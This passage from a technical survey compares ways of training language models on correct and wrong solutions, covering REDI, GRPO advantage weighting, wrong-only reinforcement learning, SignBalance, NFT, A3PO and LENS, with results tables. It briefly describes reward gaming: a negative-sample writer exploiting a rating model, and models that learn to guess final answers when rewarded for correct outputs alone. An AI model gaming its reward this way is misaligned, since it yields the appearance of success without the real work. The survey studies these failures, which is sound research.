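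$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \left[ -\frac{\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|} \right]$$

REDI combines ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solution with reversed fine-tuning on the wrong one, each averaged over the tokens. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference model. SimPO, which also trains on pairs, needs none either, but it passes the difference between the two solutions through a logistic function, so its training signal weakens once the model separates them well. REDI's signal never weakens in this way, and the term that penalises wrong solutions has no lower bound, which is the defect Wang and colleagues described in reversed fine-tuning.

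Xu and colleagues tested values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for α, the weight on wrong solutions, and settled on 0.8 because equal weights made training unstable. Suppose, for example, that an update lowers the average log-probability per token by 0.10 for the correct solution and by 0.12 for the wrong one. With α = 1, the loss falls by 0.02, so training would push the model towards this update even though it makes both solutions less likely. With α = 0.8, the loss rises by 0.004, so training would push the model away from it.

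On math tests, REDI did better than its correct-only first stage alone and better than that stage followed by DPO or SimPO. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 83.1% on MATH-500 after training on 131,000 correct and wrong examples from Open-R1, a public dataset. It matched or beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled using 800,000 of its own examples. The two models learned from different data, so comparing them shows little about the effect of training on wrong solutions, which the comparison with the first stage isolates.

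REDI and the loss from Pang's team both give the correct solution more weight than the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues gave wrong solutions more weight in reinforcement learning, and training stayed stable, probably because their wrong samples came from the current model. A stronger model's mistakes may be texts that the student would never write, and penalising those mostly shifts probability in unintended ways.

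### Reusing what a teacher wrote during its own training

The stronger model, or teacher, has often been through reinforcement learning, during which it wrote and marked a huge number of solutions. Developers normally throw these away and sample new ones from the finished teacher. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) asked whether the old solutions could be used instead. They quote an estimate that sampling accounted for 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to OLMo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

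They trained teachers with GRPO, using 16 samples per problem, and saved each sample with its mark and the average log-probability of its tokens. GRPO computes both anyway. Their recipe then has two stages:

1. Take the problems that the teacher always solved. For each, fine-tune the student on the correct solution with the highest saved log-probability.
2. Take the problems that it solved only sometimes, from easy to hard. For each, pair the likeliest correct solution with the likeliest wrong one and train the student with DPO.

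The baseline was ordinary distillation, fine-tuning on correct solutions newly sampled from the finished teacher. Averaged over students and tests, the recipe scored 0.37 points lower than the baseline in mathematics and 0.89 points higher in programming. It needed no new samples, whereas ordinary distillation needed 58.3 million tokens for mathematics and 17.6 million for programming. Fine-tuning on one randomly chosen old correct solution per problem scored below the baseline by 1.95 points in mathematics and 4.44 in programming.

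The wrong solutions helped make old data as useful for training as new data, but they didn't produce a better student than ordinary distillation did. The savings depend on access to the teacher's training records, which outside developers rarely have. Tiwari and colleagues ran each configuration with only one training seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

They also compared DPO on pairs with fine-tuning on correct solutions selected by the same rule. DPO did as well or better for most of the five students. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which stayed close to its untrained accuracy, and it did worse than fine-tuning for LFM2.5-1.2B with one of the two mathematics teachers. These two students assigned the lowest probability to the teacher's correct solutions.

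Starting with fine-tuning on the easy problems raised Gemma's score on MATH500 from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the three students that already gave the teacher's solutions a fairly high probability, it changed the score by at most three points in either direction. Similarly, fine-tuning before DPO didn't help Llama-2, which was trained on its own samples and so already gave the correct solutions a reasonably high probability.

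For Gemma, though, an earlier method that uses imitation alone, GRAPE, beat the whole two-stage recipe by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with the other. GRAPE fine-tunes each student on the correct solutions to which that student already assigns the highest probability, so every student has to score every saved solution.

### Which wrong solutions to use

A problem with several correct and several wrong samples offers many possible pairs, and so far researchers have chosen among them for convenience. Pang's team paired solutions in the order they were listed. Tiwari and colleagues found that choosing the teacher's most likely solutions instead of random ones raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.7 points in DPO. The same rule raised accuracy by 1.5 points in plain fine-tuning, which uses no wrong solutions, so most of the benefit in DPO may come from better correct solutions rather than from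 likelier mistakes.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write wrong solutions. They argue that a model soon learns to avoid obvious blunders, and that it learns more from solutions that look sound but end in the wrong answer, which they call plausible negative samples.

The writer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 200 steps on a reversed reward. Four measurements go into it:

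- **Format.** The solution must have a reasoning part and a final answer in the right places, and a language model must confirm that it contains real calculations.
- **Answer.** The final answer is either correct or wrong.
- **Apparent quality, r<sub>q</sub>.** A separate model with 4 billion parameters, trained to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones, rates the solution from 0 to 1.
- **Reasoning, r<sub>c</sub>.** A language model scores relevance, consistency, obedience to the instructions and freedom from repetition, also combined into a number from 0 to 1.

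The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_q + 0.5\,r_c & \text{well-formed, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_c & \text{well-formed, correct answer} \\ -1 & \text{badly formed} \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution in good form earns a reward between 1 and 2, and a correct one earns at most 0.5. Without the penalty for bad form, the writer could easily produce wrong solutions by leaving out the final answer. The quality rating comes in coarse steps, which makes it harder for the writer to raise its reward through tiny changes that only the rating model responds to.

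To use the results, Di and colleagues sampled correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve, paired them with wrong ones from the writer, and ran DPO. They did this on three models that had already gone through GRPO, and tested them on five mathematics sets and two sets of science questions. The table gives the average over all seven, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
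|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, then fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| GRPO, then DPO with the model's own wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| GRPO, then DPO with wrong solutions from a writer trained by an LLM judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| GRPO, then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are higher than the published ones, which divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The correction doesn't change the order.

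The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning, but the paper's results don't support that figure. The gain over GRPO alone is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points for the three models. In the published averages for the 7B model, 2.03 is the difference between plausible wrong solutions and fine-tuning on wrong ones.

Gains this small are hard to tell from noise. The 7B model's best result was on the 2024 AIME competition, where its score rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, a gain of about one problem in thirty. The model did worse on three of the other six tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its score fell 3.5 points. Getting these results requires training a rating model and then training a writer with reinforcement learning.

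Plausible wrong solutions compare more favourably with the models' own mistakes, doing better by 1.2 points for the 7B model, 5.0 for the 3B model and 0.9 for Llama. All three models did worse after DPO with their own mistakes than after GRPO.

For the 7B model without prior GRPO, training on plausible wrong solutions raised the average on the mathematics tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. Removing the quality rating from the writer's reward lowered the average to 32.3%, below that of the untrained model. Removing the format requirement gave 31.5%. Removing the requirement that the answer be wrong gave 27.0%, presumably because DPO then penalised many correct solutions.

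The writer learned to make mostly errors of knowledge, such as using a false theorem in an otherwise orderly argument, whereas the ordinary wrong samples mostly had faulty logic. A language model classified these errors. "Plausible" has a narrow meaning here, since it depends on a rating model that scored the wrong solution higher in almost one in five pairs from MATH-500.

Di and colleagues didn't test wrong solutions chosen by their edit distance from the correct one, but they cite a 2025 study by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses taught models much more than random wrong answers did. But in the studies covered in the previous sections, Setlur and colleagues gained somewhat from pairing dissimilar solutions, and Razin and colleagues saw the most harm from pairs with similar hidden states.

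These findings may be compatible. A wrong solution can seem as plausible as a correct one but take a different route, in which case penalizing it would affect few of the correct solution's steps. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied plausibility and overlap separately.

The models' own mistakes might also have done better under gentler training. Di and colleagues used plain DPO, without the likelihood term that made such a difference for Llama-2, and a learning rate fourteen times that of Pang's team, though on much smaller models.

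## Reinforcement learning with correct, wrong or both kinds of samples

GRPO rewards correct samples and penalises wrong ones in the same update, so a better score afterwards doesn't show which half caused the improvement. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one copy of a model on only its correct samples and another on only its wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong samples did almost as well as GRPO and kept more variety in its answers. Wrong-only training worked less well in later experiments on other models, and in one of them it produced gibberish.

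### Each half of the reward alone

With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is the sum of a term for correct samples and a term for wrong ones, and either term can serve as the training objective. Correct-only training in this sense resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that the current model writes new samples for every batch. Zhu and colleagues used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, in batches of 1,024 problems with eight samples each. Each half-run skipped the samples of the other kind, so it learned from fewer samples per batch than GRPO or PPO did. Afterwards they drew 256 solutions to every test problem. The table gives pass@k in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

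| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

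On MATH, wrong-only training came within 0.6 points of GRPO at pass@1, although it never rewarded a correct solution. At pass@256, wrong-only training matched the untrained model, while GRPO was 1.4 points below it and correct-only training was 5.7 points below. On a test of 5,000 problems, 5.7 points is about 285 fewer problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Correct-only training was already behind the untrained model at pass@4.

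Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls when a model gets better at problems it often solves and worse at problems it rarely solves. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on 1%. Its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 61%.

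Correct-only training seems to narrow the range of solutions the model produces. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell quickly in the correct-only run. It stayed close to the untrained model's level in the wrong-only run, with GRPO and PPO in between. The correct-only run also had the largest share of training problems on which all eight samples were correct. Its test accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it. This fits the softmax rule, by which rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including other correct ones.

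The AIME figures are much weaker evidence. The competition has 30 problems, so 53.3% is 16 problems, compared with 15 for GRPO, 14 for the untrained model and 13 for correct-only training. The pass@256 estimates are also noisy because they use only 256 samples per problem, so the formula just counts the problems that the model solved at least once. Drawing more than 256 samples should reduce this noise.

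Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. No trained model spreads its answers that evenly, but a model with more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance, and pass@256 counts the problem as solved. This could explain some of the advantage of wrong-only training on AIME.

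The comparison with GRPO and PPO is also slightly biased. The GRPO and PPO runs included a fixed-strength penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left this penalty out of the two runs that used only correct or only wrong samples because they found that those runs did better without it.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, has an optional "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking switched off. This tests whether training can bring out an ability the model already has, since with thinking on it scores 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 and 97.8% at pass@64. Wrong-only training raised the non-thinking scores to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO raised them to 93.9% and 98.2%. Correct-only training didn't improve the model, and it clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23, another competition test. Zhu and colleagues suggest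 that rewarding correct samples strengthens whatever kind of answer is already most common, here the short non-thinking kind, and suppresses better ones.

The last row of the table is their own method. Weighted-REINFORCE keeps both halves but multiplies the reward for correct samples by λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

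Setting λ = 1 gives REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. Setting λ = 0.1 gave the best or joint best score on MATH for every k up to 64, and on AIME for every k above 1. The margins over wrong-only training were mostly below one point. The small reward for correct samples seems to matter more in long runs, where it prevents the decline that occurs with wrong-only training.

### Models on which one half fails

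In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two other models. Qwen3-8B-Base is a general model with no training beyond pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. For training with both kinds of samples, the researchers used DAPO, a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability, skips problems on which all the samples get the same mark, and drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

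Training on both kinds worked best on all three models, but the single halves failed in different ways:

| Model | Correct samples only | Wrong samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, less than with both | Improved, less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model began to guess answers | Reward went up and down without lasting progress; some output became garbled |
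| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Qwen3-8B-Base failed in two ways that seem like opposite extremes. With only rewards, its solutions shrank until it wrote just a final answer. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a full solution. With only penalties, some of its output became nonsense. Each update moved probability from the tokens the model had just used to others, and Tang and colleagues think this made it drift into text it would normally almost never write.

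This result is some evidence against the view that penalties preserve what the model already knows. A single update moves most of the probability it takes from a penalised token to other plausible tokens. But the next update penalises those tokens too if they lead to another wrong answer, and there is no reward for correct samples to counteract this.

Wrong-only training harmed the DeepSeek model but still led to better accuracy on held-out problems than correct-only training, even though its reward on the training problems fell faster or grew more slowly. The correct-only run may have overfit its training problems.

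Tang and colleagues also counted short sequences of tokens to measure how the content of the solutions changed. Their "sharpening" score is the share of sequences in a new solution that had appeared in earlier correct ones, and their "discovery" score is the share that had never appeared before. Correct-only training scored highest on sharpening and wrong-only training on discovery, with DAPO in between. They conclude that wrong samples help the model find new ways of reasoning. The discovery score can't quite support that, because garbled text also consists of sequences that have never appeared before.

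The Llama result that Zhu and colleagues added later agrees with Tang's. The abstract of Zhu and colleagues' conference paper lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beside the two Qwen models and reports that wrong-only training consistently improves on the base model. But according to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, every method made Llama worse, though wrong-only training harmed it least. If the summary is right, the abstract's claim holds only for the Qwen models.

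### Why the experiments disagree

A good starting model makes wrong-only training safer, because the probability taken from a wrong answer goes mostly to answers that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training included a lot of reasoning text, and Qwen3-4B could already solve 94.5% of the MATH problems in its other mode. In both cases the next most likely answer was often correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably had fewer good alternatives. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled DeepSeek model is the strongest of Tang's three at mathematics, and training on one half still damaged it.

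The training schedules also differed. Zhu and colleagues made four updates on each batch of samples before drawing new ones, while Tang and colleagues made sixteen and ran for 300 steps. By the sixteenth update, the samples come from a noticeably older version of the model, which makes penalties riskier. Neither team varied the number of updates, so this is only a plausible reason for the difference in results.

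Wrong-only training can still work well over a long run. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested it through all three stages of an established training recipe. On tests that resembled the training data, the model did about as well as with standard reinforcement learning, and it did better on some unfamiliar or deliberately noisy tests. The paper treats wrong-only training as preparation in which the model learns to avoid low-quality answers. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that it could serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

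The two main experiments overlap on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their results there disagree less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues object that wrong-only training only matched DAPO at pass@32. In Zhu's results, wrong-only training led GRPO at pass@32 by just 1.8 points on both MATH and AIME 2025, which is about half a problem on AIME. DAPO was also a stronger baseline than GRPO because it allows larger increases in token probability, which keeps more unlikely tokens in use and so preserves variety.

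The choice of k also explains why some researchers see little need for wrong samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on correct samples alone came close to GRPO. The other experiments also found small gaps when the model had a single attempt. Correct-only training was 2.2 points behind GRPO on MATH in Zhu's table, and removing the penalties from GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score by only 1.3 points in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. A developer who needs one good answer per question might accept that. The gap is larger when the model gets many attempts. It may also grow later in training, because correct-only training learns nothing from a problem on which every sample fails.

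### How GRPO already weights rare mistakes

GRPO doesn't treat all wrong samples alike. If a group has n<sup>+</sup> correct and n<sup>−</sup> wrong samples, its advantages simplify to

$$\hat{A}^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}, \qquad \hat{A}^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{n^+}{n^-}}$$

The size of a reward or penalty therefore depends only on how many samples of each kind there are. For a group of eight:

| Correct samples | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total on each side |
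|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

Among eight samples, a lone mistake gets seven times the penalty that each of seven mistakes gets. The total penalty for a problem's wrong samples always equals the total reward for its correct ones, so a lone mistake takes the whole penalty. The problem as a whole still has less weight than one with four correct and four wrong samples. The difference in penalty per mistake grows with group size, and a single mistake among 64 samples gets −7.9.

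As a model improves, more of its groups look like the last row. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, tracked this while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on MATH. After 240 steps, most samples had advantages just above zero, while the few remaining mistakes had large negative advantages. Late in training, GRPO therefore mostly gives small rewards for what the model already does and strong penalties for rare mistakes.

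Those penalties may change the model less than their size suggests. Zhou and colleagues also found that the model's confidence in its own text rose towards 100% for both correct and wrong solutions. At a probability of 0.99, even an advantage of −2.65 lowers a token's logit by only 0.027 per unit of step size, while at 0.5 an ordinary advantage of −1 lowers it by 0.5. The model can therefore keep making a mistake it is confident in, even after many penalties.

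Their remedy, CoDaPO, gives each problem a value based on the model's confidence and its share of wrong answers, weights the updates by that value, and samples the most valuable problems again. This shifts training away from problems the model has already solved and those it almost never solves. Training with CoDaPO raised the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 30.6% to 71.5%.

The other end of the table has a different weakness. When only one sample is correct, GRPO gives it a large reward, and that sample may be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, worked out how often this could happen. Let p<sub>r</sub> be the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer, and p<sub>g</sub> the chance that it gets there by guessing when it doesn't. The share of correct samples that come from reasoning is

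$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g}$$

On a question with four options, p<sub>g</sub> is a quarter. If the model reasons correctly one time in ten, only 31% of its correct samples come from reasoning, and GRPO rewards the other 69% just as strongly.

About 56% of the MATH training problems have short answers that a model could guess, such as small whole numbers. Always answering "2" would be right for 2.7% of the problems, and the ten most common answers together account for 20.6%. The share of guessable answers is highest, at 69%, among the easiest problems, which a weak model solves first. These rewards can therefore encourage guessing, as in the extreme case of Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess when trained only on correct samples.

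Wang, Basu and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantages with a rule called SignBalance:

$$\hat{A}^{+} = c, \qquad \hat{A}^{-} = -\,c\,\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

Here c is a constant. Every correct sample now gets the same reward, however rare it is, but the penalty for a wrong sample depends on the mix of correct and wrong samples. The paper nevertheless describes the size of the update as independent of that mix. With c = 1 and the counts taken from a group of eight samples, a lone wrong sample gets −7, compared with −2.65 in GRPO. The rule is equivalent to GRPO with each problem's update multiplied by √(n<sup>+</sup>/n<sup>−</sup>), which moves weight from hard problems to easy ones.

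On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, SignBalance averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. The gain came mainly from multiple-choice tests and others with few possible answers, as the theory predicts. Some of these tests are small, and the increase from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT-Math appears to be four questions out of 64. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only one point.

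### Learning from mistakes with a supervised loss

Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, the method in *NFT* (2025), gets penalties out of ordinary supervised learning. Let r be the share of the old model's solutions to a problem that are correct. The old model is then a mixture of two distributions, one over its correct solutions and one over its wrong ones:

$$r\,\pi^{+}(y \mid x) + (1 - r)\,\pi^{-}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

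The goal is π<sup>+</sup>, the same target that ReST-EM fits by training on correct samples. But since the old model and r are known, a candidate for π<sup>+</sup> determines a candidate for π<sup>−</sup>:

$$\pi^{-}_{\theta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r\,\pi^{+}_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{1 - r}$$

Training then works on both kinds of samples:

1. On a correct sample, raise π<sup>+</sup><sub>θ</sub>, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
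2. On a wrong sample, raise π<sup>−</sup><sub>θ</sub>, again with the ordinary loss.
3. Because of the minus sign in the formula, raising π<sup>−</sup><sub>θ</sub> lowers π<sup>+</sup><sub>θ</sub> for that sample.

Only one network needs training, since π<sup>−</sup><sub>θ</sub> is calculated from it. For Alice's apples, r is 3/8. Sample 6, "3 − 2 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0", has a probability of 1/8 under the old model. Before training, π<sup>−</sup><sub>θ</sub> also gives it 1/8, and the loss is 2.08. If training reduces its probability under π<sup>+</sup><sub>θ</sub> to zero, π<sup>−</sup><sub>θ</sub> gives it 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. This loss can't go lower, whereas the reversed fine-tuning loss has no lower bound.

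The method also weights samples much like GRPO does. At the start of training on a batch, the gradient of the loss gives each wrong sample a weight of r/(1 − r) relative to a correct one. For Alice's apples that is 0.6, the same ratio as between the sizes of GRPO's advantages, −0.77 and +1.29. SignBalance also has this ratio. The three methods therefore make their first update on a problem in the same direction, but differ in how much each problem counts. Their updates then diverge because the supervised penalty weakens as the wrong sample becomes less likely. Once the sample's probability has halved, its weight has fallen from 0.6 to 0.23.

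### How much weight to give each kind

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different weights on correct and wrong samples, multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the other kind alone. The effect depended on the ratio between the two, since doubling the rewards had about the same effect as halving the penalties. More weight on correct samples made the training reward rise faster, but the answers became shorter and less varied. More weight on wrong samples did the opposite. Accuracy on held-out problems was highest when correct samples had half the weight of wrong ones.

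That looks far from the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE, but the two numbers are on different scales. Tang and colleagues started from advantages in which rewards and penalties already balance, so a ratio of 0.5 makes the total reward on a problem half the total penalty. Weighted-REINFORCE starts from plain rewards of +1 and −1, so its balance changes with accuracy:

| Correct samples out of eight | Total reward divided by total penalty, λ = 0.1 |
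|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.70 |

On a problem the model rarely solves, Weighted-REINFORCE is almost the same as wrong-only training. It reaches Tang's ratio of 0.5 when the model gets about 83% of its samples right. Each number could be close to optimal for its own training runs but not for the other's.

Tang and colleagues also ran Weighted-REINFORCE. It beat DAPO on all three of their models, by about one point on average, including the two that wrong-only training had failed to improve. This result is independent support for the method, and it suggests that a small reward for correct samples is enough to prevent the collapse.

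The exact ratio may matter less for a weaker model. In a side experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang, Basu and colleagues weighted correct and wrong samples at +1 and −1, then at +2.5 and −1. The averages were 35.09% and 35.05%, respectively. They didn't try giving correct samples less weight than wrong ones.

### Choosing tokens as well as samples

The same sample can contain tokens that widen the model's choices and tokens that narrow them. Tang and colleagues changed the weight of the most or the least probable fifth of the tokens in each sample and watched the entropy:

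| Tokens given more weight | Effect on variety |
|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct samples | Falls faster |
| Unlikely tokens in correct samples | Rises |
| Likely tokens in wrong samples | Rises |
| Unlikely tokens in wrong samples | Falls |

The last row is consistent with the squeezing effect. It also means that penalties don't always preserve variety, which is easy to miss when a whole wrong sample gets a single penalty.

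Their method, A3PO, gives extra weight to the two groups of tokens in the middle rows. At training step s it multiplies their advantages by

$$\max(\rho - \alpha s,\; 1), \qquad \rho = 2,\; \alpha = 0.005$$

and leaves all other tokens alone. Suppose sample 5 for Alice's apples has an advantage of −0.77. At the first step the likeliest fifth of its tokens get −1.54, at step 100 they get −1.16, and from step 200 on they get −0.77 like the rest. Training lasts 300 steps, so the final third is ordinary DAPO. The extra weight has to fade because heavy penalties widen the mismatch between the sampling and training software, which can make training collapse.

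Tang and colleagues tested it on three mathematics sets, the science questions of GPQA and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. These are the averages over all five, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

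Gains of three to five points over DAPO are large for a change of this size, and they appear on every test. Each method's scores come from the checkpoint, out of up to sixty, with the best average on these same five tests, so they are somewhat too high. This selection raises every method's scores, especially those that vary more between checkpoints.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2% over the three mathematics sets with the full method and 48.3% without extra weight on either correct or wrong samples. Giving extra weight to only the correct samples or only the wrong ones gave 50.8% in both cases, so the two kinds contributed about equally. Keeping the extra weight at full strength throughout gave 51.8%.

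The contribution of the wrong samples is hard to explain with the softmax rule. The most probable fifth of the tokens in a solution will mostly be routine ones with probabilities very close to 1. The penalty barely changes these probabilities, so doubling it should have little effect. Perhaps the small updates from many such tokens add up because the tokens share parameters.

### Other tasks and larger models

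All the direct comparisons between training on correct samples and training on wrong samples trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Evidence from other tasks comes from methods that use both kinds of samples and change the penalties.

Wang, Basu and colleagues used SignBalance to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, with up to four searches per question. The model's answers were exactly correct for 37.8% of questions on average over six sets, against 36.0% for Search-R1, the method their set-up was based on. Most of that difference comes from one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 27.6% to 35.2%. They argue that an agent with many searches can reach the right answer by chance in many ways, so GRPO rewards pointless searches as strongly as useful ones. The higher score fits this argument, but they didn't measure whether the searches improved.

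*ResRL*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. It addresses a concern, also raised in Deng's work on GRPO, that the penalties in wrong-only training suppress text that correct and wrong solutions share. The method first finds the main directions along which the hidden states of correct solutions vary. It then splits the hidden state of each token in a wrong solution into a part along those directions and a remainder, and uses the remainder to set the strength of the penalty. A token that looks like part of a correct solution has a small remainder, so it can receive a much smaller penalty.

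On mathematics, *ResRL* beat Zhu's wrong-only training by 9.4% in average accuracy over 16 samples and by 7.0% in pass@128. The pass@128 lead is notable because variety at large k was the main strength of wrong-only training, and sparing the shared text seems to have increased that variety. *ResRL* also had a higher average than the other methods compared across twelve tests in mathematics, programming, agent tasks and function calling.

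## Problems on which every attempt is wrong

GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every sampled solution is wrong, because each reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. This happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. Some researchers penalise the failed attempts anyway, while others change the task so that some attempts succeed.

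### How often whole groups fail

If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G samples in a group fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. When p is 5%, the probability is 66% with eight samples and 44% with 16, so an all-wrong group doesn't prove that the problem is beyond the model. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model given one prompt answered only 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly. At that rate, about 40 of 6,400 groups of eight would have included a correct sample. A better prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to provide a training signal.

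In ordinary runs the waste is smaller but still large. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16 samples per problem in *Don't Waste Mistakes*. Nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report more than 35% for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in *Train Less, Learn More*. At 45%, a developer has to sample 1.8 times as many problems to get the same number of useful groups.

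A model's average accuracy underestimates how often every attempt at a problem is wrong, because many problems have success rates near 0 or 1. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with four samples per problem. If the model had solved every problem 25% of the time, roughly its accuracy before training, all four samples would have been wrong in 32% of groups. In one logged run, the figure was 55%.

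Groups of attempts that are all wrong can still affect the model if training penalises drift from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this on 190 MATH problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. With no reward signal, the drift penalty dominated the updates.

### Penalising confident mistakes

Feng's team wanted to learn from all-wrong groups without extra labels. Their method, LENS, treats the policy as a model of which answers are correct. It takes the chance that solution y is correct to be π(y | x)/D(x), where D(x) measures how hard the problem is. Fitting this model to the checker's marks leaves the reward for a correct solution at 1 and gives a wrong one the reward

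$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{D(x) - \pi(y \mid x)}$$

The more confident the model is in a wrong solution, the larger the penalty. For an all-wrong group, the practical version works as follows:

1. Replace π with the solution's average probability per token (a geometric mean), because the probability of a long text is always close to zero.
2. Set D to twice the highest of these averages, because estimating D properly requires a correct sample.
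3. Divide the reward by the group size.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward and multiply the result by 0.25.

Here is an invented group of four wrong solutions:

| Average token probability | Reward after step 3 | Advantage after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.017 |
| 0.8 | −0.200 | −0.004 |
| 0.7 | −0.159 | +0.006 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | +0.015 |

Subtracting the mean gives the two less confident solutions positive advantages, so training makes them more likely even though they are wrong. In an all-wrong group, LENS moves probability from confident mistakes to less confident ones. The advantages in such a group are small, at most 0.016 in magnitude with 16 samples per problem. By comparison, ordinary GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of −0.26 when one of the 16 is correct.

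### An imaginary perfect sample

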